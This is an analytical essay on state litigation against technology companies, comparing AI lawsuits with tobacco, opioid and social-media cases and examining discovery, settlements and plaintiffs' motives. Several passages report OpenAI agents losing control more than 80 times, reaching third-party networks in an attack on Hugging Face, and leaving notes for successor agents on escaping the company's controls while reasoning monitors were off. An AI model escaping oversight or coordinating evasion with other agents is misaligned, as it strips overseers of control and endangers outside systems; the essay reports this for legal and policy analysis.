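Meta owes the remaining $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on equivalent limits and comparable payments. They could do this through a settlement, because a new law requires it, or voluntarily with outside verification. If they do, Meta's daily limit for teenagers also drops from two hours to one, and its nighttime block expands to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. A new app that attracts at least five million teenagers for half an hour a day could cancel the arrangement.

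Meta has a reasonable argument for this. If Instagram alone closed at 10 p.m., many teenagers would open TikTok instead, and Meta would lose business without teenagers getting more sleep. But the arrangement also gives the states a $5 billion incentive to impose Meta's terms on its rivals, whether or not the terms suit those companies. The states in the tobacco settlement had a similar incentive to make small cigarette companies pay. The new arrangement is better in one way, because it applies to three large companies that the states accuse of similar conduct, and not to newcomers.

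OpenAI could ask for the same thing. It already answers California's suit by saying that every major lab has trouble containing its agents, and it could easily use that point to refuse expensive precautions until Anthropic, Google and Meta accept them too. States should be willing to make some of the money depend on competitors, but much less willing to let basic precautions wait, because an escaped agent does the same damage whatever other companies have promised.

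### How AI compares

The times in the table run from the first prominent public warning, except the one for social media, which starts from the attorneys general's 2021 letter. Researchers and parents had raised concerns earlier, so that figure somewhat understates the delay.

| Product | Years from first warning to main settlement | Can a harm be traced? | Social value of the product | Regulator when the suits began |
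|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | About 45 (early 1950s to 1998) | Clearly across a population; companies disputed it for each smoker | Very low | None with authority over cigarettes |
| Opioids | About 21 (2000 to 2021) | Overdoses are visible, but several companies handled each pill | High for severe pain | FDA and DEA |
| Social media | 5 (2021 to 2026) | Companies record how people use the apps, but mental illness has many causes | Mixed | None dedicated to it; the Federal Trade Commission enforces a children's privacy law |
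| AI | No main settlement yet; 44 attorneys general warned developers about child safety in August 2025 | Often for chatbot conversations; rarely for AI-assisted crime | High and very broad | No dedicated federal regulator; a few state laws |

States are getting faster at suing. Jennifer King of Stanford told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers will not have the five to seven years that social media companies had to work out how to protect children. The first state suits against OpenAI came less than a year after the 2025 warning. But even a three-year case is slow for a product that changes every few months. Instagram's notifications and likes were much the same in 2026 as when the states sued in 2023, whereas OpenAI may replace every model in the current complaints before a trial begins.

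Tobacco is a poor guide to what an AI settlement should aim for, and opioids are a closer comparison. Less smoking is almost always good, so a state could use crude tools such as higher prices. But some patients need opioids, and Engstrom and Rabin warn that a broad crackdown hurts people in severe pain. Similarly, a settlement that made ChatGPT refuse every conversation about mental health would protect some users but cut off others who had nobody else to talk to.

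The opioid crisis also shows how a safety measure can backfire. In 2010 Purdue changed OxyContin to make it harder to crush, and doctors began to prescribe fewer opioids. Many people who were already addicted switched to heroin and later to illegally made fentanyl, which by 2016 was involved in more overdose deaths than any other drug. According to one study, the new pill caused most of the rise in heroin deaths after 2010. Losing access to ChatGPT does not cause physical withdrawal, so the danger is smaller, but a determined user can switch to a downloadable model with no safeguards and no company monitoring its use. Courts should therefore consider where users go after a change, as well as whether the defendant's product has become safer.

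The tobacco companies' payments per pack are worth adapting because they gave the companies a reason to sell fewer cigarettes, whereas a lump sum punishes past conduct. A settlement with OpenAI could charge a fixed amount each time the company loses control of an agent. At $10 million per incident, the 80 losses of control it has reported would have cost $800 million, compared with the $400,000 in civil penalties that California could win if a judge applied them per incident. But OpenAI would save money by failing to notice incidents, so the charge would work only with an auditor like Meta's, and preferably with a much larger charge for unreported incidents.

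Comparing tobacco with opioids gives some support to the case for having both regulation and lawsuits. Tobacco had almost no federal regulation when the states sued, while opioids were heavily regulated. Yet the FDA approved 27 new opioids between 2009 and 2015, and the DEA let oxycodone production rise dramatically while deaths were increasing. A new AI agency could fail in the same way, and lawsuits would give the public a second chance to discover the failure. The agencies' failures also weaken the argument that courts should always defer to regulators because regulators know more.

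The evidence that lawsuits lead to regulation is weaker than Engstrom and Rabin suggest. They credit the opioid suits with contributing to new prescribing limits, stricter enforcement and two acts of Congress, but the tens of thousands of deaths each year were reason enough to act. The first act passed in 2016, before most of the governments had sued. Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco eleven years after the settlement, so other events had plenty of time to contribute. Their claim that lawsuits reveal information is much better supported, because the companies were unlikely to publish those documents voluntarily.

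In AI, the order of litigation and disclosure is partly reversed. California passed SB 53 in 2025, before any state had sued OpenAI. The law requires developers to publish safety frameworks, which cigarette companies never had to do. From the start of a case, a state can compare those frameworks with what discovery turns up, whereas the tobacco plaintiffs spent decades trying to prove what the companies knew.

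## Does discovery tell the public what AI companies know?

The public can read millions of tobacco company documents because the states made publication part of a settlement. Without a clause like that, most of what plaintiffs obtain in discovery stays with the lawyers. AI cases have already revealed facts that developers had kept private, but mostly at trial, which few cases reach, or through a state investigation.

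### From a company's files to the public record

Suppose the Raines' lawyers want the emails in which OpenAI staff discussed shortening GPT-4o's safety review. They send a written request, and OpenAI has 30 days to respond. It can object that the request is too broad, that the emails are irrelevant, or that they contain privileged legal advice. If the two sides can't agree, the Raines can ask the judge to order OpenAI to hand over the emails. The judge then weighs the emails' importance against the cost of finding them.

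When OpenAI produces emails in a lawsuit, it usually does so under a protective order that both sides' lawyers drafted in advance. The company can mark documents confidential without asking the judge about each one, and then only the lawyers, their experts and a few others may read them. In 1984 the Supreme Court upheld a protective order against the Seattle Times, which wanted to publish what it had obtained as a defendant in a lawsuit.

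A document usually becomes public only when a lawyer uses it in court. If the Raines attached an email to a motion in a federal court in California, OpenAI would need "compelling reasons" to keep it sealed if the motion concerned the merits of the case, but only "good cause" if it concerned a side issue. OpenAI could cite a trade secret as a compelling reason, but not embarrassment. Journalists can ask the judge to unseal a document, as they did with the opioid shipment data. At trial, anyone in the courtroom can normally see the exhibits.

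Even when a case goes to trial, the public sees very few of the documents produced in discovery. In 2010 Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporate defendants, helped survey large companies about their major cases. In cases that went to trial in 2008, the companies had produced an average of 4,980,441 pages, and the lawyers had marked 4,772 of them as exhibits, or about one page in a thousand. The group used these figures to argue that discovery is wasteful.

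Settlement usually ends disclosure because the parties stop filing motions. The model protective order of the federal court in Northern California gives each side 60 days after a case ends to return or destroy the other's confidential material. Garcia settled before trial, so the public may never learn what Character Technologies' staff wrote about the risk to teenagers. A company with damaging records has good reason to pay extra to settle early, and a family that needs the money would find the offer hard to refuse.

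### What Musk's lawsuit brought out

Musk's case against OpenAI is the main exception. In January 2026, more than three months before the trial, the court unsealed thousands of pages. According to Techyes, they included parts of depositions by Altman, Nadella, OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, its former technology chief Mira Murati, and its former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

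Greg Brockman's private notes were the most damaging item. Fortune (2026) reports that in September 2017, while the founders were arguing with Musk over control, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" That November, he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Brockman then wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit if they might change course three months later. Judge Gonzalez Rogers quoted the notes in her order sending the case to trial. Outsiders could hardly have obtained them without a lawsuit. The notes are strong evidence of what one founder wanted in 2017, but they are irrelevant to whether OpenAI's models are safe.

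Other testimony helped explain why the board fired Altman in 2023. At the time, the directors' only public explanation was that he had not been "consistently candid". Sutskever disclosed in his deposition that he had sent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

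Less came out about safety, which Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers to leave aside, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. But Piedmont Exedra reports that on one day the jury heard a former safety employee, a former director and a governance expert all suggest that OpenAI was not fulfilling its mission.

The former safety employee, Rosie Campbell, testified about OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal group that reviews models before release. She did not think the model in question was very dangerous, but she wanted the company to follow its safety processes reliably before the stakes rose, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The public already knew of a similar problem from a 2024 New York Times report that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. The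 trial added sworn testimony and cross-examination. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company.

The most useful disclosure about safety was a few sentences of testimony on May 12 from Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that many other times the committee had delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. Not For Private Gain reports that he also said nobody at the company had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its power. But the public still doesn't know which models were delayed or why, and Musk's lawyers had little need to ask in a case about charitable assets.

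So far, outside groups have used this evidence more than officials have. Not For Private Gain relied on Kolter's testimony to rate one term of the restructuring agreements as met, a rating that helps OpenAI. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition also relied on the trial record when it asked Bonta to reopen the deal. According to Economic Security Project, the coalition argued that the record showed poor accounting for the nonprofit's assets. Bonta does not appear to have acted on the request.

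### The 80 incidents

California got its most important fact without discovery, while it was still investigating the Hugging Face attack. California Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 30, 2026, which his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to the state's investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026) quotes Bonta as saying that they involved "access to third-party networks and websites". If that is true of most of them, they were more serious than harmless glitches inside OpenAI's own systems, though nobody outside the investigation can say how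 much damage they did.

In the complaint, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, his office has seen what OpenAI told other organizations about some incidents, but not its employees' communications with each other.

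OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and would keep sharing information, according to Boone. In that statement he neither disputed the number of incidents nor explained why OpenAI had not turned over internal records. OpenAI has a reasonable excuse for some delay, since Bonta sued only 47 days after serving the September subpoena and a large document search can take months, but the short timeline would not explain a failure to describe incidents the company had already counted.

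Now that California has sued, it can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce the records and to penalize the company if it refuses. The suit also let Bonta publish the number. California law generally forbids state officials to reveal private business information they obtain by investigative subpoena, but lets them use it in court.

The public has learned very little so far from other states' investigations. In June 2026, 42 states demanded records about ChatGPT's treatment of minors and its sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear (eWeek, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). In early August, 15 attorneys general wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face attack and the notes an agent had left for its successors on escaping OpenAI's controls (The Next Web, *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*). Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General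 (2026) ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the attack. Iowa, which had drafted the 15-state letter, filed its own suit in October.

OpenAI published the fullest account of the attack in a technical report on August 26. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, published an independent investigation the same day. Not For Private Gain uses OpenAI's report to show that OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running during the tests.

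OpenAI released more about this attack than the public has learned from any lawsuit over its models. It was under heavy pressure because Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in and several states were asking for records. When Alabama's subpoena arrived, OpenAI said it would share its report with the authorities and publish its findings, according to KION. But OpenAI chose what to publish, and the full number of incidents came out only through California's investigation.

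### Discovery as a form of regulation

Some legal scholars think discovery should also serve people outside the courtroom. In *Discovery as Regulation* (2020), the Stanford law professor Diego Zambrano compares discovery to the subpoena power of federal agencies. Congress relies largely on private plaintiffs to enforce many laws, and they could not do so without access to a company's files. Zambrano argues that discovery also changes behavior across an industry, because companies that expect an opponent to read their records have a reason to avoid misconduct.

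Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, argued in *When All Else Fails* (2007) that agencies regulating risky products depend heavily on information from the manufacturers, who have little reason to look for bad news or pass it on. Plaintiffs' lawyers have a financial motive to find it and the legal power to demand it.

Wagner's argument applies well to AI because developers hold nearly all the evidence about how their models behave before release. Zambrano's applies less directly, since private plaintiffs can't sue for penalties under California's AI safety law. Even if a judge kept the documents confidential, discovery might deter misconduct because the company could lose the case. But regulators and researchers would learn nothing from those documents.

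The alternative is a law that requires developers to report.

| | Discovery | Mandatory reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow: Brockman's notes became public 17 months after Musk filed the case that went to trial | Fast: 15 days for most incidents in California, and 72 hours in New York from 2027 |
| Coverage | Anything relevant to the claims, but only at companies that someone sues | Every large developer, but only the events the law lists |
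| Accuracy | Original records and sworn testimony, which the other side can challenge, though lawyers choose what to use | The developer's own summary, with penalties for false statements |
| Public access | Mostly what lawyers file or show at trial | In California, anonymized annual summaries; the reports are exempt from public records requests |

Mandatory reporting is better than discovery for facts that are easy to define, such as how often agents escape. Since California's duty to report a loss of control applies only when someone is hurt, OpenAI could keep most of the 80 incidents to itself. With a broader definition, the state would have known about each one within about two weeks. Discovery is better for finding out what executives knew and why they went ahead, because few companies would volunteer that. It can also expose a false report. If a developer told the state about 27 incidents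 and its own log listed 80, a plaintiff with access to the log would notice.

### Private chats as evidence

The records that show how a chatbot behaves are often its users' private conversations. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing over copyright and wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. Wang's order ended in September, but in November she told OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

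OpenAI had proposed a sample of that size but objected to handing over whole conversations, saying more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. Removing names only partly protects people's privacy when they describe their own jobs, families and illnesses. Altman has complained that conversations with ChatGPT lack the legal protection given to conversations with a doctor or lawyer.

Safety cases will lead to similar demands, because a state that wants to show how often ChatGPT encourages delusions has to look at strangers' chats. It could manage with far fewer than 20 million. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.01%, a random sample of one million messages would contain about 100 with signs of psychosis or mania, and the range of likely error would be:

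2 × √100 = 20, or about 20% either way

A sample of 20 million would reduce the error to about 4%, but few legal questions depend on that difference. A judge could also have a neutral expert read the sample and give both sides only the totals.

Plaintiffs lose some privacy too. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial service and for any eulogies. Friends and relatives may know things about his state of mind that help show what caused his death. But the request resembles the cigarette companies' questioning of smokers' childhood friends, and other grieving parents may not sue if they expect the same treatment.

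### Subpoenas to critics

Parties to a lawsuit can also demand documents from people who aren't part of it. By NBC News's count, OpenAI used Musk's case in 2025 to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including The Midas Project and Encode AI. According to Feedbagel's *42 State Attorneys General Launch Coordinated Probe Into OpenAI*, a sheriff's deputy served the subpoena on Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode.

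OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode. The funding question was fair, at least when put to a group that had taken a side in the case. But Calvin said OpenAI also wanted Encode's private communications about SB 53, then a bill that Encode supported. Those communications had very little to do with whether OpenAI broke a promise to Musk.

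Neither group stopped criticizing OpenAI. In 2026, The Midas Project accused it of violating SB 53, and Calvin co-wrote Not For Private Gain's September review of the restructuring agreements. That review is well documented, but OpenAI had subpoenaed one of its authors. The subpoenas may still have done harm. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said insurers refused to cover the group because of the dispute, and a smaller organization might have decided to keep quiet.

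### Writing less and promising less

If a company expects opponents to read its records, it can behave better or keep fewer records. In 2008, facing several legal and regulatory disputes, Google chose to keep fewer by setting employees' internal chats to disappear after a day by default. It left the setting in place for years, including during antitrust litigation. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve relevant chats and let a jury assume that the missing messages would have hurt its case. Google lost, but the verdict couldn't show what the deleted messages said.

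No comparable evidence about AI developers is public, but they face similar pressures. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that negligence law can discourage a company from investigating a danger, and their warning applies to employees as well. Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. A state has good reason to look for witnesses, but an engineer who expects to become one may raise the next concern in person and leave no record.

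Some legal advice favors keeping fuller records. Elizabeth Och, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, argues that risk assessments, test records and audit trails can help a company defend itself. She is more wary of promises, and warns in *Negligence & AI* that a plaintiff can turn a statement about best practices into a "self-imposed duty" that the company failed to meet. She still recommends adopting safety policies, as long as they are realistic and the company follows them.

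OpenAI's two safety frameworks look at first like an example of this caution. The Frontier Governance Framework, written for legal compliance, lacks the commitment to stop at critical capabilities and weakens a promise about outside testing. Under the voluntary Preparedness Framework, OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations, but under the newer Frontier Governance Framework it only "may solicit and obtain input". According to Not For Private Gain, the newer framework also applies largely to models released outside the company, whereas the older one covers internal use as well.

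Liability probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic, like OpenAI, separates what the law requires from what it chooses to promise. It wrote a new framework for SB 53 and kept its older safety policy as a voluntary document. Changing "will" to "may" is also a typical lawyer's edit that makes a promise almost impossible to break.

However, SB 53's small fines alone are a poor explanation. Developers would worry more about an embarrassing court finding, or a later negligence suit that used the violation as evidence. The law also can't fully explain the weaker coverage of internal use, because SB 53 applies to that too.

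Developers have also changed voluntary promises in ways that liability doesn't explain well. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally even though nobody had a good way to sue over it. In August 2026, while several states were investigating, OpenAI announced that it would add safeguards to its Preparedness Framework. If fear of lawsuits were the main influence, OpenAI should have been shortening that document. Its drafts might show why it wrote the framework as it did, but lawyers' comments on them would normally be privileged.

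### Measuring what discovery adds and what it deters

Nobody has measured whether discovery brings out more information about AI than it discourages people from recording. An auditor with access to several developers could count the written warnings and risk assessments for each major model since 2024. If these documents became rarer after the lawsuits of 2025 while the models grew more capable, companies were probably writing less down. The auditor would also need to interview staff, because fewer warnings could instead mean fewer problems.

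Researchers could test whether liability makes developers' promises vaguer by comparing developers just above and just below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. If only those above it replaced firm commitments with vague ones after the law took effect in January 2026, liability would be a likely cause. If both groups did, competition would be a better explanation. Few frontier developers are close to the threshold, so the comparison would be rough.

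To weigh the benefits of discovery, it would help to know how often a disclosed document changed what a regulator or a company did. For example, if California's case reveals what happened in the incidents that OpenAI has not described publicly, and other developers fix the same weaknesses, that benefit would outweigh a good deal of caution in how engineers write their emails. But if OpenAI settles while the records are still sealed, other developers may learn only that counting such incidents gives a state something to sue over.

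## Whose interests do the lawsuits serve?

Defendants often answer a lawsuit by attacking the plaintiff's motives. OpenAI has called Musk a competitor bent on sabotage and says California singled it out for a problem every major lab has. A bad motive doesn't make a true accusation false, but it can influence which companies plaintiffs sue, what their lawyers look for in discovery, and what they accept in a settlement.

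### Musk and his companies

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it became one of OpenAI's main rivals, according to Fortune. He first sued OpenAI in 2024. In February 2025, while he was asking the court to stop OpenAI's restructuring, he made an unsolicited offer of $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI turned it down.

OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims against Musk in April 2025, accusing him of a years-long campaign of harassment through the press, social media, legal claims and "a sham bid". Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaims in August 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI’s harassment claims denied in court* (2025). As of early December 2026, she does not appear to have decided whether they are true.

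The bid is ambiguous evidence. If it had succeeded, a competitor would have controlled OpenAI, and even a failed bid could complicate the restructuring. But a high offer can help a charity by making it harder for insiders to take its assets cheaply. The Foundation received a stake worth about $130 billion, a third more than Musk had offered. The public record doesn't show whether his bid helped raise that figure.

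Gonzalez Rogers worried that Musk would use the trial to enrich himself. In April 2026, Musk promised not to seek an award for himself, xAI or any fund he controls, according to MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026). The pledge is evidence against a purely selfish motive, but it covered only money. Removing Altman and Brockman and dismantling OpenAI's for-profit structure would have greatly helped xAI even if all the damages went to charity.

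The other suits by Musk's companies look more like ordinary commercial fights. In August 2025, X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI for billions of dollars over an alleged monopoly (Curriden, *Elon Musk Hires Carrington Coleman and NY Firm to Battle Apple, OpenAI*, 2025). The next month, xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its trade secrets through employees who had changed jobs. Judge Rita Lin dismissed one version of that case in February 2026 and the next on June 15. South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the second dismissal was with prejudice, so xAI cannot file the claim again. Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to reveal secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew of any leak.

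### How a losing suit can pay

A company can profit by raising a rival's costs, because the rival may then have to raise its prices or cut back. In *Use of Antitrust to Subvert Competition*, Baumol and Ordover (1985) applied this idea to antitrust suits. A successful plaintiff can collect three times its losses, and they thought this created "a direct incentive for protectionist activity" (quoted in *Private Antitrust Enforcement*).

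Suppose an AI company spends $20 million on a suit it is certain to lose. The suit makes some business customers nervous about signing long contracts with the defendant, and enough of them switch to bring the plaintiff $50 million in extra profit. It loses in court and still comes out $30 million ahead. In general:

gain from suing = chance of winning × award + profit from the rival's trouble − legal costs

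If the plaintiff also had a 10% chance of proving $100 million in losses under antitrust law, which triples the award, its expected gain would rise by 10% × $300 million = $30 million, to $60 million. A bereaved family doesn't profit from a rival's trouble, so it has no such financial return from a suit it expects to lose.

*Private Antitrust Litigation* models strategic lawsuits and finds that smaller companies in industries with many competitors are more likely to file them than large companies in concentrated industries. The finding only partly fits xAI, which was smaller than OpenAI when it sued but competes in a concentrated industry, since few companies train frontier models.

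There is little sign that Musk's suits did OpenAI this kind of damage. It finished its restructuring while he was suing, and raised $122 billion a month before the trial. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported after the verdict that OpenAI was still on track for one of the largest stock listings ever. OpenAI had to pay legal fees and suffered some embarrassment, but nobody has shown that it lost many customers because of the litigation. The theory explains why a competitor might sue without much hope of winning, but it doesn't establish that Musk did so or that the tactic worked.

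### Lawyers on a percentage

A law firm that works for a contingency fee pays for the case itself and takes a share of any recovery. Some states could hardly sue a large technology company otherwise. In Bloomberg Government's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* (2025), Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, says his consumer team has six or seven lawyers on any given day. He says small states use contingency fees because they don't want to risk taxpayers' money. Hilgers is one of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026.

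Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states have the same counsel but don't name the firm. It may be Kibler Fowler & Cave. In *Retention of Special Counsel* (April 29, 2026), the Iowa Attorney General's office asked a state council for permission to hire that firm on a contingency fee to investigate OpenAI and possibly sue it. The office described the claims as novel and likely to need extensive resources, and said a procurement process was not feasible. It left the fee to a separate agreement. Nothing in the request connects the firm to the other seven states.

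Florida hired a different firm, according to Keller Postman's announcement, *Florida Files First-in-the-Nation Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), which does not state the fee. Voters therefore know very little about what private lawyers could earn from these cases.

Legal fees in earlier technology cases have been large. Bloomberg Government found that one firm typically charged states 20%. Another, Norton Rose Fulbright, could earn up to $371 million, about 27% of a $1.38 billion privacy settlement between Texas and Google. That settlement did not require Google to change its practices.

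A percentage fee rewards the firm for winning money but not for changing the developer's conduct. Suppose OpenAI offers a state either $500 million with no new obligations, or $200 million plus an independent inspector for its model tests. If the inspector is worth $400 million to the state's residents, the second offer is worth $100 million more to them than the first. But a firm on a 20% fee would earn $100 million from the first offer and only $40 million from the second. The attorney general makes the choice, but an office with six consumer lawyers will rely heavily on the firm's advice.

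The fee can also influence which cases a state brings. Douglas Gansler, a former Maryland attorney general who now leads a law firm's practice in this field, says firms "always shop cases to the AGs". Firms have good reason to offer cases with large potential recoveries. If a judge counted each of OpenAI's 80 losses of control separately, California could win $400,000 in penalties, and a firm's 20% share would be $80,000. No firm would pay for years of litigation to earn that. Contingency fees therefore suit claims about advertising to millions of consumers much better than claims about careless testing.

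The October suits only partly fit this criticism. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the eight states are seeking injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI meets specific safeguards. The states' lawyers would earn nothing directly from such an order, though the threat of one might persuade OpenAI to pay more. Outside firms also represented some of the states that sued Meta, and the Meta settlement limits teenagers' use, such as to two hours a day by default.

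### Elections, donations and settlement money

The eight states sued 20 days before the November 2026 elections. The attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia announced the litigation together at the Iowa Capitol, as Opsahl (2026) reported in *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts*. Six of the eight offices were on the ballot that year, including Arizona's, where the Democrat Kris Mayes was up for re-election.

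The election is a poor explanation for the decision to sue, though it may explain the date and the news conference. Montana and West Virginia do not elect their attorneys general again until 2028, and California sued 13 days after the vote. Iowa was already looking for lawyers in April, months before the attack on Hugging Face, although that was also in an election year.

Attorneys general from both parties are pursuing AI companies. Of the twelve states known to be suing OpenAI, nine have Republican attorneys general and three have Democratic ones. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Republicans lead all 15 states that demanded answers about Hugging Face in August, while Letitia James, a New York Democrat, led the large group that subpoenaed OpenAI in June. Gibson Dunn's *The Rise of the State Attorneys General* (2026) lists AI and young people's online safety among the few priorities that attorneys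 general of both parties share. This agreement makes a partisan vendetta unlikely, but it also means that suing an AI company is good politics almost everywhere.

Technology companies that develop AI have donated more than $2 million since the start of 2025 to the Republican and Democratic campaign committees for attorneys general, according to Moore's *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Google gave each committee $250,000, Meta $200,000 and Amazon $125,000. Anthropic gave $250,000 to the Republican committee in May. The same month, xAI gave $25,000 to the Democratic committee, although it was suing California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, over a disclosure law and he was investigating its chatbot.

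OpenAI made its first gift to the Democratic committee, $75,000, in April 2025. At the time, Bonta and Delaware's Kathy Jennings, both Democrats, were reviewing the company's restructuring. OpenAI gave the Republicans the same amount a month later. There is no public evidence that the money bought anything, though the timing looks bad. Attorneys general from both parties have since sued OpenAI.

Settlement money gives states a reason to sue companies that can pay. Meta (2026) puts the participating states' share of its August settlement at about $12.7 billion over ten years, which they can spend on online safety "among other state priorities". States also have more leverage when a company is about to sell shares. The Next Web (2026) pointed out in June that OpenAI would have to disclose the multistate investigation in its prospectus. *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to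 review OpenAI* (West Virginia Attorney General) reports that ten states led by Montana asked the SEC to examine the company's filings especially strictly. The states say they want to protect public employees' retirement funds, which is a legitimate reason, but two of them are also suing OpenAI and would benefit if the pressure led it to settle.

Florida also has leverage from a criminal investigation of OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened the investigation in April 2026, two months before he filed the civil suit, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. A company that fears prosecution may settle a civil claim even if the claim is weak.

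### What a settling company can gain

Besides paying as little as possible, a defendant may want a settlement that also constrains its competitors. Suppose monitoring every agent test would cost a developer $300 million a year, and the resulting delays would lose it another $700 million in profit to faster competitors. If the competitors had to follow the same rule, most of the $700 million loss would disappear. The developer could sensibly pay the states several hundred million dollars extra for a settlement that pushed its competitors to follow the rule too. It would gain even more if smaller companies could not afford the monitoring and left the market.

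A settlement cannot directly bind a company that didn't sign it, but it can give states a reason to pursue that company, as the tobacco agreement did. Meta agreed to pay about $5.3 billion more if its rivals accept similar limits and make matching payments, but it may not expect to owe that money. It planned to record a legal expense of about $10 billion, which is roughly what ten yearly payments of $1.27 billion are worth today at 5% interest, with nothing left for the extra $5.3 billion. If Meta never has to pay the extra money, the clause will have mainly let both sides announce a bigger settlement.

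### True claims from self-interested plaintiffs

The same rivalry was behind two of the suits, but the judges treated them differently because the evidence was different. Judge Lin threw out xAI's trade secret claim because the company could not connect OpenAI to any theft. Judge Gonzalez Rogers sent Musk's charitable trust claim to trial because he had some evidence for it. OpenAI called that suit "baseless" and part of a pattern of harassment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The jury later found only that Musk had sued too late.

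A competitor may also be the only private plaintiff who can afford such a case. California could have brought the charity claim itself, but its attorney general's office declined to join Musk's suit. The office refused to reconsider in June 2025, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025), which also covers the initial refusal. Attorney General Bonta later negotiated his own terms with OpenAI. Without Musk's suit, OpenAI's executives would probably never have had to answer these accusations before a jury.

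OpenAI also sought the states' help, asking Bonta and Jennings three weeks before the trial to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). An attorney general can use evidence from either company without adopting its demands.

A plaintiff's motive affects what it leaves out of a case more than what it includes. A rival AI company has little reason to press questions about safety testing that it would struggle to answer itself. It can also drop a well-founded claim in exchange for a private benefit, such as a license or a supply contract, and the public would then get nothing from the case.

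### Safeguards and their gaps

Standing rules stop some competitors from suing. In 1977 the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust claim by bowling centers against Brunswick, an equipment maker that had taken over failing centers and kept them open. The plaintiffs wanted the profits they would have made if those centers had closed. The court held that antitrust law does not compensate a business for facing more competition. But the rule does not stop a competitor who has a separate right to sue, as Musk had because he was a donor.

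Early dismissal worked in the trade secret case, though it took about nine months. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI "failed to plausibly allege" knowing misuse even after rewriting its complaint. A weak claim can still reach discovery, where most of the expense begins, if the complaint is well written.

Federal judges can also punish lawyers who file a case to harass someone or run up costs. The other side must first give the lawyers 21 days to withdraw the filing. In the Ninth Circuit, judges cannot impose this punishment for a complaint that has a reasonable basis in fact and law, whatever the plaintiff's motive.

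The law on sham suits has a similar gap. People who go to court are generally immune from antitrust liability for doing so. Under a 1993 Supreme Court decision, a defendant who wants to overcome that immunity must first show that no reasonable person could have expected the suit to succeed. Only then does the court ask whether the plaintiff was using the legal process itself, rather than its outcome, to hurt a competitor. A suit with a 20% chance of success is therefore usually protected, even if the plaintiff's emails show that it only wanted to drain a rival's funds. OpenAI would have trouble showing that Musk's charity suit was a sham, since it reached trial. It has a better argument about his $97.4 billion bid, if it can show that he never meant to go through with it.

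Settlements of class actions and derivative suits need a judge's approval, and consent judgments need a judge's signature. Judges don't normally review a private settlement between two competitors. Even when approval is necessary, the judge usually hears from two sides that both want the deal. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved Meta's settlement with 27 states on the day they announced it.

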